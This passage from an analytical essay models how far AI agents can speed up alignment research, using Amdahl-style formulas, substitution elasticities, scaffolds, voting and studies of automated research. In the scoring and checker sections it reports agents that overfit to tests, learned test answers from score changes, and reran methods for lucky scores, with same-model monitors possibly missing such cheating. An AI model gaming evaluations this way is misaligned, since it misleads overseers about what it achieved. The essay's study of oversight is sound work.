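| 30 minutes | 1.5 | 2.9 |

A half-hour handoff is plausible for research that needs careful instructions. It would cut the speedup from one-hour subtasks by more than half, and the speedup from four-hour subtasks by about a quarter. Anyone deciding how short to make AI tasks for safety reasons therefore needs to know how long handoffs take, but nobody seems to have measured this for research.

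Review time is only slightly better understood. METR's trial suggests a review share of about 11%, and the GDPval figures suggest about 27%, but neither comes from people checking work they had handed over to AI in full. A study by He and colleagues counted reviews and comments but did not record how long people spent reading. None of these studies measured how many more mistakes people find when they review for longer.

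An alignment team could collect much of this information on its own projects. The person in charge would estimate each subtask's length in advance, then record the time spent on specification, interventions, review and repairs. The team could plant known errors in the AI's work to see how many the reviewer finds. It would also need to do some randomly selected subtasks without AI, because people's guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken are unreliable. METR's second trial suggests that this last step would be the hardest to get people to accept.

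## Is the human part a fixed ceiling?

Even with better measurements, the formula could still be wrong about how people respond to AI. Like Amdahl's law, it assumes that a job's size and the proportions of its parts stay the same however quickly one part can be done. It therefore treats the sycophancy project as the same 100 hours of work whether or not the researcher has AI.

People often change how they work when part of it gets faster. A researcher whose AI writes code in minutes could train many more versions of her model. She could use the AI's advice to choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. She could also drop steps that only made sense when coding was slow. The project includes eight hours of comparing candidate methods and planning, partly to avoid spending days building the wrong one. If building is fast, she might skip half of that and try every method.

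### How much the proportions matter

Suppose AI makes someone *a* times as fast at tasks that used to take a share *s* of her time. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out how much more she can produce in the same hours. If she needs the tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's formula gives the answer. If the faster tasks can replace everything else, she can spend all her time on them and multiply her output by *a*. Every other case falls in between, as long as she divides her time sensibly.

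Where it falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, a number for how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If coding becomes 1% faster relative to other work, the amount of code per unit of other work rises by about σ percent. At zero, the proportions never change. At one, people keep dividing their time as before and simply get more code out of the coding hours. The general formula is:

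output with AI / output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × a^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Cunningham applies it to a fivefold speedup on a tenth of someone's work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in total output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions, Amdahl's law) | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 400% |

Amdahl's law gives the lowest figure among these cases, and the gain from the same AI could be 9% or 400%. The range is narrower for someone who can delegate most of her work. If she delegates 90% of it to an AI that is 20 times as fast, and delegating itself takes no time, the range is 6.9 to 20 times.

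### Gustafson's law and the growing problem

Gustafson's law, under which people with faster machines take on bigger jobs, starts from the time a job takes on the fast machine. If people's own work takes up a share *g* of that time and the AI is busy for the rest, the speedup is:

S = g + (1 − g) × a

This is consistent with Amdahl's law. In the sycophancy project without delegation costs, the researcher works for 10 hours and the AI for 4.5, so the human share of the time, *g*, is about 0.69. With an AI 20 times as fast, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 6.9, the same as Amdahl's. Their predictions differ only when the AI gets faster. Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size, so the human share grows towards 100%. Gustafson's law assumes the total time stays the same and the AI does more work, so the human share stays constant and the speedup keeps rising.

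A similar difference matters when someone reports using AI for "a tenth of my work". In Cunningham's example, AI makes that work five times faster and tasks are done in fixed proportions. Output then rises by 8.7% if the tenth is a share of the person's working time before AI, but by 40% if it is a share of their time now.

When people apply Gustafson's argument to research, its weak point is that the additional work may not be worth much. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day on AI literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. This counts as 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he would never have spent eight hours on those reviews, so his real gain is much smaller. He guesses that people mostly use language models this way. Some developers in METR's second trial also said they had started choosing tasks that suited AI agents. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore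 asked separately about speed and value, meaning what the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

For the sycophancy project, training 40 versions of the model instead of four is useful if the best method is hard to predict. If the researcher already knew roughly what would work, she would learn little from most of the extra versions.

### Newman's bet against AI 2027

The central question in an April 2025 debate was whether people can work around a bottleneck like this. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI systems taking over AI research. It estimates how long each step towards superintelligence would take human researchers without AI help, and the median estimates add up to well over a century. It then divides these times by the expected speedup from AI, which reduces the total to a few years. The expected speedup is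 5 times once AI can match the best engineers at coding, 25 times once it can do the best researcher's job, and eventually 2,000 times.

Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that building AI models involves many activities, including collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that some would be hard to automate. He pointed out that Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speedups as small as two. A speedup of 2,000 is possible only if almost none of the work stays slow.

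The scenario had already addressed a simple version of this objection. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed that up at all. Amdahl's law seems to limit the overall speedup to a factor of two. But if AI is extremely good at choosing experiments, each discovery takes fewer of them, so the same number of experiments could produce more than twice the progress.

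Newman accepted that this could help but thought it treated research as the product of two factors, when research has many parts and strength in some can't always make up for weakness in others. He also expected AI to learn to run experiments before it learned to choose good ones. In the comments he gave an example of 200 activities, where AI is hugely better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and no real help with the last 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, progress can speed up at most 100 times.

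Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the AIs in the scenario would be at least as good as people at everything that matters, and much faster. Even if they were only as good as people at the 10 difficult activities, doing them 30 times as fast would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. He thought a serious objection would have to be about computing power, because faster thinking does not produce more chips, but he saw room to adapt there too. He guessed that a typical employee at an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of computing power as the best one, and that much better judgement might make a fixed amount of it over 100 times more useful. Kokotajlo and Lifland broadly agreed with him about the bottlenecks.

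Newman conceded that his argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do, but the term was meant to describe an AI with no important weakness anywhere in the process. He later withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. He still found the largest speedups hard to believe, though he admitted this might be a failure of intuition. His remaining doubts were about how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks, and whether such speedups were possible with limited computing power, data and human experts.

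Greenblatt won the argument about AI that replaces people completely, but Newman's original point still holds for a project that needs a person. The researcher in the sycophancy project can't work 30 times as fast, so of the replies to Newman, only the one about better experiments helps her.

### What eight times as much code implies

People's actual behaviour offers some evidence on how far they can shift their work. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, lead author of its time-horizon paper, took Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before and asked how much more research this implied. He measured this as *researcher uplift*, where an uplift of two means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything.

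Kwa divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and meetings. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, roughly the median answer when he asked people what seemed reasonable. He also assumes, pessimistically, that AI doesn't help with the other half.

If code and other work are needed in fixed proportions (strict complements), each piece of code is useful only with a matching amount of other work. Someone with a 40-hour week might spend 20 hours on code and 20 on the rest. If AI then writes all the code instantly, she can spend all 40 hours on the rest and do twice as much of it, so she can use twice as much code, but no more. In general, if coding used to take a share *s* of her time, the amount of code she can use grows by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 in this example.

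An eightfold rise doesn't fit. Either some of the new code is not equivalent to the old code, or people can partly substitute code for other work. Kwa first assumes the second and uses a standard economic formula in which σ is one, known as Cobb–Douglas:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

If code rises eight times and other work stays the same, output rises by 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83 times.

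He then varies σ. For each value, he works out how much faster coding must have become for people to end up with eight times as much code:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
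| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people would produce eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they would put more hours into it, so a smaller speedup would be enough. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, a chart of the same model, shows these two effects almost cancelling. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when code output rises about 7.4 times.

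Kwa thinks the top rows are implausible because they require enormous speedups and researchers who hardly code anymore. He concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5.

The result is more sensitive to the assumed share of time that researchers used to spend on code. The Cobb–Douglas uplift would be 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about the share and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

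### Is it really eight times as much?

Kwa's own doubts are mostly about the code, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when they had access, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold.

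Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done either by hand. To allow for this, Kwa tries a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. Correcting for verbose code as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

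Finally, the method assumes that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. But they may write more code just because it has become fun, and Kwa does not correct for this.

Overall, Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. One colleague, Nate Rush, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times and the argument fails.

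If researchers used to spend half their time on code, fixed proportions would allow code output to double at most, so a 2.5-fold rise would only just rule them out. If code used to take 60% of their time, fixed proportions would allow exactly a 2.5-fold rise. The evidence for substitution therefore depends on most of the additional code being worth having.

Data from public software projects give more reason for doubt. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers on GitHub before and after they started using AI tools, with similar developers from a year earlier as a control group. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines changed by 741%, to about 8.4 times the previous level, which is nearly the same multiple as at Anthropic. But proposed changes rose by only 65%, and software releases by about 20%.

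These developers may have been working on less valuable things than Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic's figure counts only merged code. A release can also get better without counting as two. Still, applying Kwa's method to these developers' lines of code would give an estimated uplift of 2.9, far more than the rise in proposed changes or releases.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the gap with a model in which each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity that best fits their results for autocomplete tools is about 0.25, well below Kwa's minimum. At that value, their formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if human effort at every later stage stayed the same. They call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the true one.

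The two elasticities measure different things, so both could be right. Kwa's describes how researchers trade coding against other work when they are free to rearrange their time. The GitHub one describes how well more output from one stage, such as code, makes up for a lack of human effort at the next, such as review. Review is the bottleneck for the researcher in the sycophancy project, so the GitHub estimate of 0.25 is more relevant to her.

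### Faster researchers and faster research

Even a correct estimate of researcher uplift would overstate how much faster research goes, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt separates the two in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If everyone worked twice as fast and also had twice as much computing power for experiments, research would go twice as fast. If only the people speed up, they end up waiting for results. His best guess at the relationship is:

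research speedup = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

With no additional computing power, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 becomes a research speedup of 1.77. Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents, and the values he considers somewhat plausible give speedups from about 1.4 to 2.1.

Overall progress in AI speeds up even less, since Greenblatt attributes about a third of it to larger training runs rather than better research. By his method, a research speedup of 1.77 makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. This helps explain why Kwa estimates an uplift above two while Anthropic reports that AI has not come close to doubling its overall pace. Kwa and Anthropic may also disagree about the uplift itself. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic's staff with Mythos Preview was only about 1.55.

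It is also unclear how far better thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that the two were strong substitutes in their main model. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest AI models, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, in which case faster researchers alone would achieve little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls these findings inconclusive.

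Computing power limits the sycophancy project less than the researchers' time does, because its training runs are short. Computing power could easily be the bigger limit for a team studying the largest models.

### When a rule sets the ceiling

Suppose an alignment team requires a person to review every subtask before anyone uses the result. Kwa's estimate comes from people who could shift their time to wherever it did the most good, including by spending less of it on review, as developers did at the company He and colleagues studied. The team's rule doesn't allow people to cut back on review this way, and no amount of code, data or analysis from the AI can replace it.

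In the model by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, useful AI output is the smaller of what the AI produced and what people had time to review, so unreviewed output counts for nothing. They use this to describe how software development works, but a rule requiring human review would impose the same limit even on an AI that rarely made mistakes.

The ways around Amdahl's law then help the researcher less:

- **Doing more of what became cheap.** Each one-hour subtask still takes 15 minutes, including review. Even if additional AI work could completely replace the 10 hours she keeps for herself, she would get four hours of work done per hour. Fixed proportions already give her a speedup of 3.1, so perfect substitution raises it only to 4.
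- **Choosing better experiments.** This works, because a subtask nobody needs is also one nobody has to review. If good advice let her reach the same result with 60 subtasks instead of 90, the project would take 25 hours, a speedup of 4.0. An infinitely fast AI would give her only 3.6.
- **Dropping steps.** She can skip some of the planning, but not the reviews.

She can also ask for more within a single subtask. Training 40 versions of the model with different settings takes hardly any more skilled work than training four, since the AI runs the same script each time. She might review one script and one table of results in both cases. As in Gustafson's law, the problem grows while her review time stays nearly the same. This only works for repetition, because 40 different training methods would each need their own review.

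If reviews take 10% of the task length, the rule limits the speedup to a factor of 10. Even if the AI did all 100 hours of work instantly and handoffs took no time, she would still have 10 hours of reading. With the review share from the GDPval figures, the limit is 3.7, as Lijo calculated. Better AI could raise these limits by producing work that is easier to check, but the rule presumably requires her to check each subtask properly, which takes some minimum amount of time.

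Unless a rule fixes it, the human part may keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace each other, some of which only people can do. The human-only share falls by a constant percentage with each 1% improvement in technology. If it dropped from 10% to 5%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 10x to 20x. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that progress could keep accelerating despite hard-to-automate tasks, if automation advances quickly enough. These results are theoretical, but they show why a bottleneck in today's research need not be permanent.

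A rule requiring human review keeps part of that human share in place after the technical need for it has gone. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing work that AI *could* do from work it actually does, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people in the job. An alignment team has such a rule in order to keep a person there. But the rule limits only the teams that follow it, so a competitor that drops it can go faster without a better AI.

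## Can software connect the subtasks instead of a person?

If no rule requires a person to review every subtask, a team can let separate runs of a model do the subtasks while a scaffold takes over the researcher's jobs in the working loop:

| The researcher's job | What a scaffold uses instead |
|---|---|
| Dividing the project and specifying each piece | A coordinating model that splits the work and writes instructions |
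| Remembering what has happened so far | Notes and files that each new run reads |
| Checking results | Tests, votes among repeated answers, or a second model |
| Fitting the pieces together | Code that passes each result on and repeats failed runs |

The scaffold that Chen and colleagues built handles projects much like the sycophancy one. Four AI agents first survey the literature. Five others then try to fix the fault, working in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each starts every round in a fresh session, so it reads a file of its earlier attempts, the survey, and a leaderboard of everyone's results. It picks a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any score, so it can't invent a justification afterwards. One monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checks that it matches the paper. The agent trains the model, a separate program scores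 it, and the score and code go to a forum that the other agents can read.

This scaffold has no coordinating model. Each agent decides for itself what to try next, but people still decided which fault to fix and how to score it.

### Ten one-hour subtasks make one ten-hour subtask

If a scaffold runs the sycophancy project's one-hour subtasks in groups of ten and the researcher sees the work only after each group, she has nine handoffs instead of 90. Reviewing everything would still take her an hour per group. Automatic checks might let her read much less, so the review share in the last row is 2% instead of 10%.

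| Arrangement | Handoffs (hours) | Review (hours) | Waiting for AI (hours) | Work she keeps (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checks every subtask | 9.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 3.1 |
| She sees every tenth result | 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 24.4 | 4.1 |
| She sees every tenth result, with a 2% review share | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 5.8 |

The second row matches the formula's result for ten-hour subtasks because, for the researcher, ten linked one-hour subtasks are the same as one ten-hour subtask. She writes one specification, waits half an hour and gets ten hours of work to review. The software may start a new run for each hour of skilled work, but nobody checks the results between runs, which matters if she kept tasks short for safety.

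These totals also assume that nothing fails. If each subtask succeeds 95% of the time, all ten in a group succeed only 60% of the time. If she has to restart every failed group and review everything, the speedup is 2.9, slightly below the 3.0 she gets by checking each subtask. If automatic checks catch and fix four out of five failures, a group succeeds 90% of the time, and with a 2% review share the speedup is 5.6. So nearly all of the gain from linking the subtasks depends on how good the checks are.

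### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most striking demonstration of automatic checking. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to solve the whole puzzle alone did well with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate then fell to zero as disks were added.

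Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each run received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed that position to the next run.

For each move, the software collected answers from several runs until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single run is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong runs make the same mistake, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then:

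chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a run makes one mistake in a thousand moves, a solver without voting has practically no chance of getting through a million. If the solver accepts a move only once it leads by three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a billion times, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead makes an error about a thousand times rarer. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, and the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

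The software also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Long answers were a sign of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter answers. The system solved the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed only the first three votes, though one needed 18 rounds.

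Very small pieces suit this method because votes count only if the answers match exactly, and long answers rarely match. At one mistake per thousand moves and with the same lead, giving each run 1,000 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much per move as giving it one. Giving it 10,000 moves would cost about 22,000 times as much. A person wants longer subtasks because each one requires a handoff from her, but a handoff between two runs takes no human time. A scaffold can therefore cut the work as finely as necessary and still present it to the researcher as one large piece.

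### Why the puzzle suits voting

The voting formula works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If runs get a move right 40% of the time and the wrong runs all give the same answer, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right move only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes the result worse, and at ten votes the figure falls to 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where this happens. Two blocks of counters have to swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. Most moves are easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting on single moves failed on versions that take fewer than 200 moves. The Towers of Hanoi has over a million moves, but they are all about equally easy.

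Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by making some subtasks larger. When runs disagreed about a move, the software asked for the next eight moves instead of one, because a wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later. It then combined the answers from overlapping sequences of moves. This let o4-mini solve versions with up to 13 counters on each side. A run that covers only one move can't reveal an earlier mistake, just as an AI that starts each subtask fresh can't detect that the arithmetic dialogues were thin.

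Research differs from the Towers of Hanoi in several other ways:

- **The strategy is unknown.** Meyerson and colleagues put a correct strategy into every prompt and set the size of the steps in advance. They call their subject "execution" and leave what they call "insight" for later work. In research, finding the strategy is much of the job.
- **Good answers don't match.** Two good sets of 500 dialogues would have hardly a sentence in common, so software can't count votes for them. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide which answers are equivalent, but that model can be wrong too.
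- **The current state doesn't contain everything.** The position of the disks is all anyone needs to choose the next move. A half-finished experiment depends on what people tried earlier and why they dropped it.
- **Nobody can measure the error rate first.** The right move is known for every position, so Meyerson and colleagues could test models on a sample of moves and work out how many votes they needed before starting.

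The researchers have begun to extend the method to tasks where models also divide the work. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, and others vote on the proposals. So far the researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, where each problem still has exactly one right answer.

### Research with an automatic score

Software can run a research project without voting if it can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

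The score measured how much of a performance gap a method closed, from zero, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to one, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

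The agents had a forum, a shared store of code and access to a program that scored their predictions, but no fixed sequence of steps. In early tests, a fixed workflow did worse because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tried the idea in a small experiment. The agents still needed some direction. Those that started from different, loosely described research directions improved faster and reached higher final scores than those without them, which soon converged on a few similar ideas.

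The 0.97 exaggerates how much the agents discovered. They could submit unlimited answers and so tune their methods to the test, and some found ways to learn test answers from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. On new data, the best method worked for both maths and coding problems, while another worked only for maths. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly and think a richer way of scoring answers might work better.

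Chen and colleagues' agents faced more safeguards, including a benchmark that they never saw. Their best methods improved scores for all ten faults on that benchmark and also worked on larger models. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. For sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap with the full scaffold, in the runs that tested parts of it.

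The comparison included 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after an average of 6.4 hours. They tried about 150 methods per fault, and the best of that many noisy scores will look better than it really is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks and refining what the agents find.

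Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference in 30 runs, compared with 30 runs where they chose their own. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, but these later agents used a newer model and began with a literature survey, which may already have given them enough directions to explore.

One result suggests that these methods can work beyond small models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on a test covering all ten faults, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covers only those faults, so it doesn't show that the two models are about equally safe overall.

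Neither study reports how many hours people spent on setup, so nobody can calculate a speedup, in the sense used here, from either one. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into making their tests hard to cheat on, and Chen and colleagues validated every benchmark before using it. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role in the weak-to-strong study. In the sycophancy project, the researcher would decide once, very carefully, what counts as a sycophantic answer, instead of reviewing 90 results. That could save a lot of time, but only if she can turn the decision into a score.

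### Research without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a person can't connect the subtasks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables has changed. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

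The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. The only environment problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the scaffold. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The experiments were badly chosen, the conclusions didn't follow from them, and the writing was very hard to understand.

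Most of the failures were in the researcher's part of the working loop:

- **Choosing the next piece.** One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have settled the question. The scaffold had a rule requiring 48 hours of exploration, but a second agent could waive it.
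- **Keeping to the specification.** Both papers were over the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.
- **Using the budget.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they knew their papers weren't good enough.
- **Acting on a review.** AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

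The last failure is a problem for any plan to replace human review with automatic checks. The checks found the flaws, but they listed the fatal ones beside many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. A human researcher who reads that her training data is too narrow knows she has to rebuild it. The AI reviewers also didn't always agree. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

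Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had their own views about how to answer the question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways, so a fault in one model or scaffold is a less likely explanation. The agents might do better on less original work, and the two authors did find a few minor results interesting.

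There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing the next step. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in a session with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared these suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion from the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and from the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that AI has better judgement overall. It does suggest that a scaffold could sometimes correct a researcher's mistakes, as well as the reverse.

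The successes and failures differ mainly in whether software could measure progress quickly. If a measurement takes half an hour, agents can make up for mediocre judgement by trying 150 things. Otherwise they need to know which experiment is worth doing, and in mid-2026 they often chose badly.

### What it costs agents to coordinate

Connecting agents to each other creates some of the same problems as connecting people. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who tested seven popular systems for teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. The teams were often hardly better than a single agent. The study identified 14 kinds of failure, such as unclear roles, information that never reached the agent that needed it, and one agent stopping the work too early. Better prompts did not fully fix these problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based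 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports failure rates of 41% to 87% in this line of research.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) compares teams of agents that each have only part of the information with a single agent that has all of it. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks.

How well teams of AI agents perform depends heavily on the kind of work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams did up to 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information on the web, where they could search in several directions at once. On planning tasks, where each step limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. All systems had the same total computing budget, and the teams used part of it to communicate. Agents that worked independently also amplified errors 17.2 times, because nothing caught a mistake before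 it reached the final answer. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), which bases its design on these results, a central coordinator reduced the amplification to 4.4 times and improved performance by 80.9% on tasks that divide well.

These comparisons may partly measure the effect of who gets to see what, as well as the effect of a team's structure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites work showing that most of them can't separate the two. Silo-Bench withholds information on purpose, so it shows how badly agents share what they know, and a team with common files should lose less. Results from the research scaffolds fit this explanation. Wen and colleagues got the best results when they copied every finding into each agent's own workspace, because agents that had to search a database missed things they didn't know to look for. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the share of the sycophancy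 gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They tried this only once, so the drop is only weak evidence that sharing helped on balance.

Coordination between agents slows the researcher only modestly if all it adds is computing time. If it doubled the AI's running time, her total with a 2% review share would rise from 17.2 hours to 21.7, and the speedup would fall from 5.8 to 4.6. Running independent subtasks at the same time could recover the added time. Coordination slows her more when it produces mistakes that she has to find.

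### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose 5% of subtasks go wrong and the first checker catches four out of five of these errors, leaving 1% of subtasks wrong. An equally good, independent second checker would reduce that to 0.2%, and a group of ten subtasks would then succeed 98% of the time. If the second checker misses exactly the errors the first one missed, the group still succeeds only 90% of the time, and the second approval gives the researcher false reassurance.

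Even the Towers of Hanoi produced some shared mistakes. In a test on 10,000 moves, two rounds of answers from the same model were never both wrong on the same move. But over the full puzzle, when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected by chance. Discarding suspicious answers removed much of the overlap.

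Using a different model might help more. Pushkin and Abbé found that the moves one model kept getting wrong were mostly different from the ones another got wrong. Monperrus also proposes training AI reviewers to admit when they don't know, because a model may simply approve work when an unsure person would usually speak up.

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both for the agents and for the monitor that approved their code. They later searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision about what counted as cheating, so the 2.4% includes only cheating it could recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

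*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that when research is hard to judge, AI systems may make systematic errors that both other agents and human reviewers miss, even if no AI is scheming. A team would then be confident in a wrong result. The researcher's own review is her last protection against this. At a 2% review share, she has 12 minutes for every ten hours of work, which is enough to read what the automatic checks reported but not to find what they missed.

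## Can AI write the task specifications?

In many scaffolds, a coordinating model writes the instructions for each subtask. A more cautious team could hand over only the drafting of specifications. The researcher would correct and approve each draft and still review every result. The time this saves her depends on how much of the specification the AI can find in the project's files and how much only she knows.

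### The parts of a specification

The order for 500 training dialogues in the sycophancy project has four parts:

| Part | Example | What an AI could draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dialogues that teach the model to keep a correct answer when the user disagrees | Clear wording, once it knows what she wants |
| Context | Last week's arithmetic dialogues were thin | Anything that someone has written down |
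| Constraints | No questions copied from a benchmark | Standard rules, but not her unstated preferences |
| Test of success | No factual error in at least 48 of 50 dialogues | Routine checks, but not ones that occur to her only after she sees a result |

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, based on a study of how AI agents failed at 33 office tasks. It includes the test of success in the goal and adds a separate category for inputs, such as which file to use.

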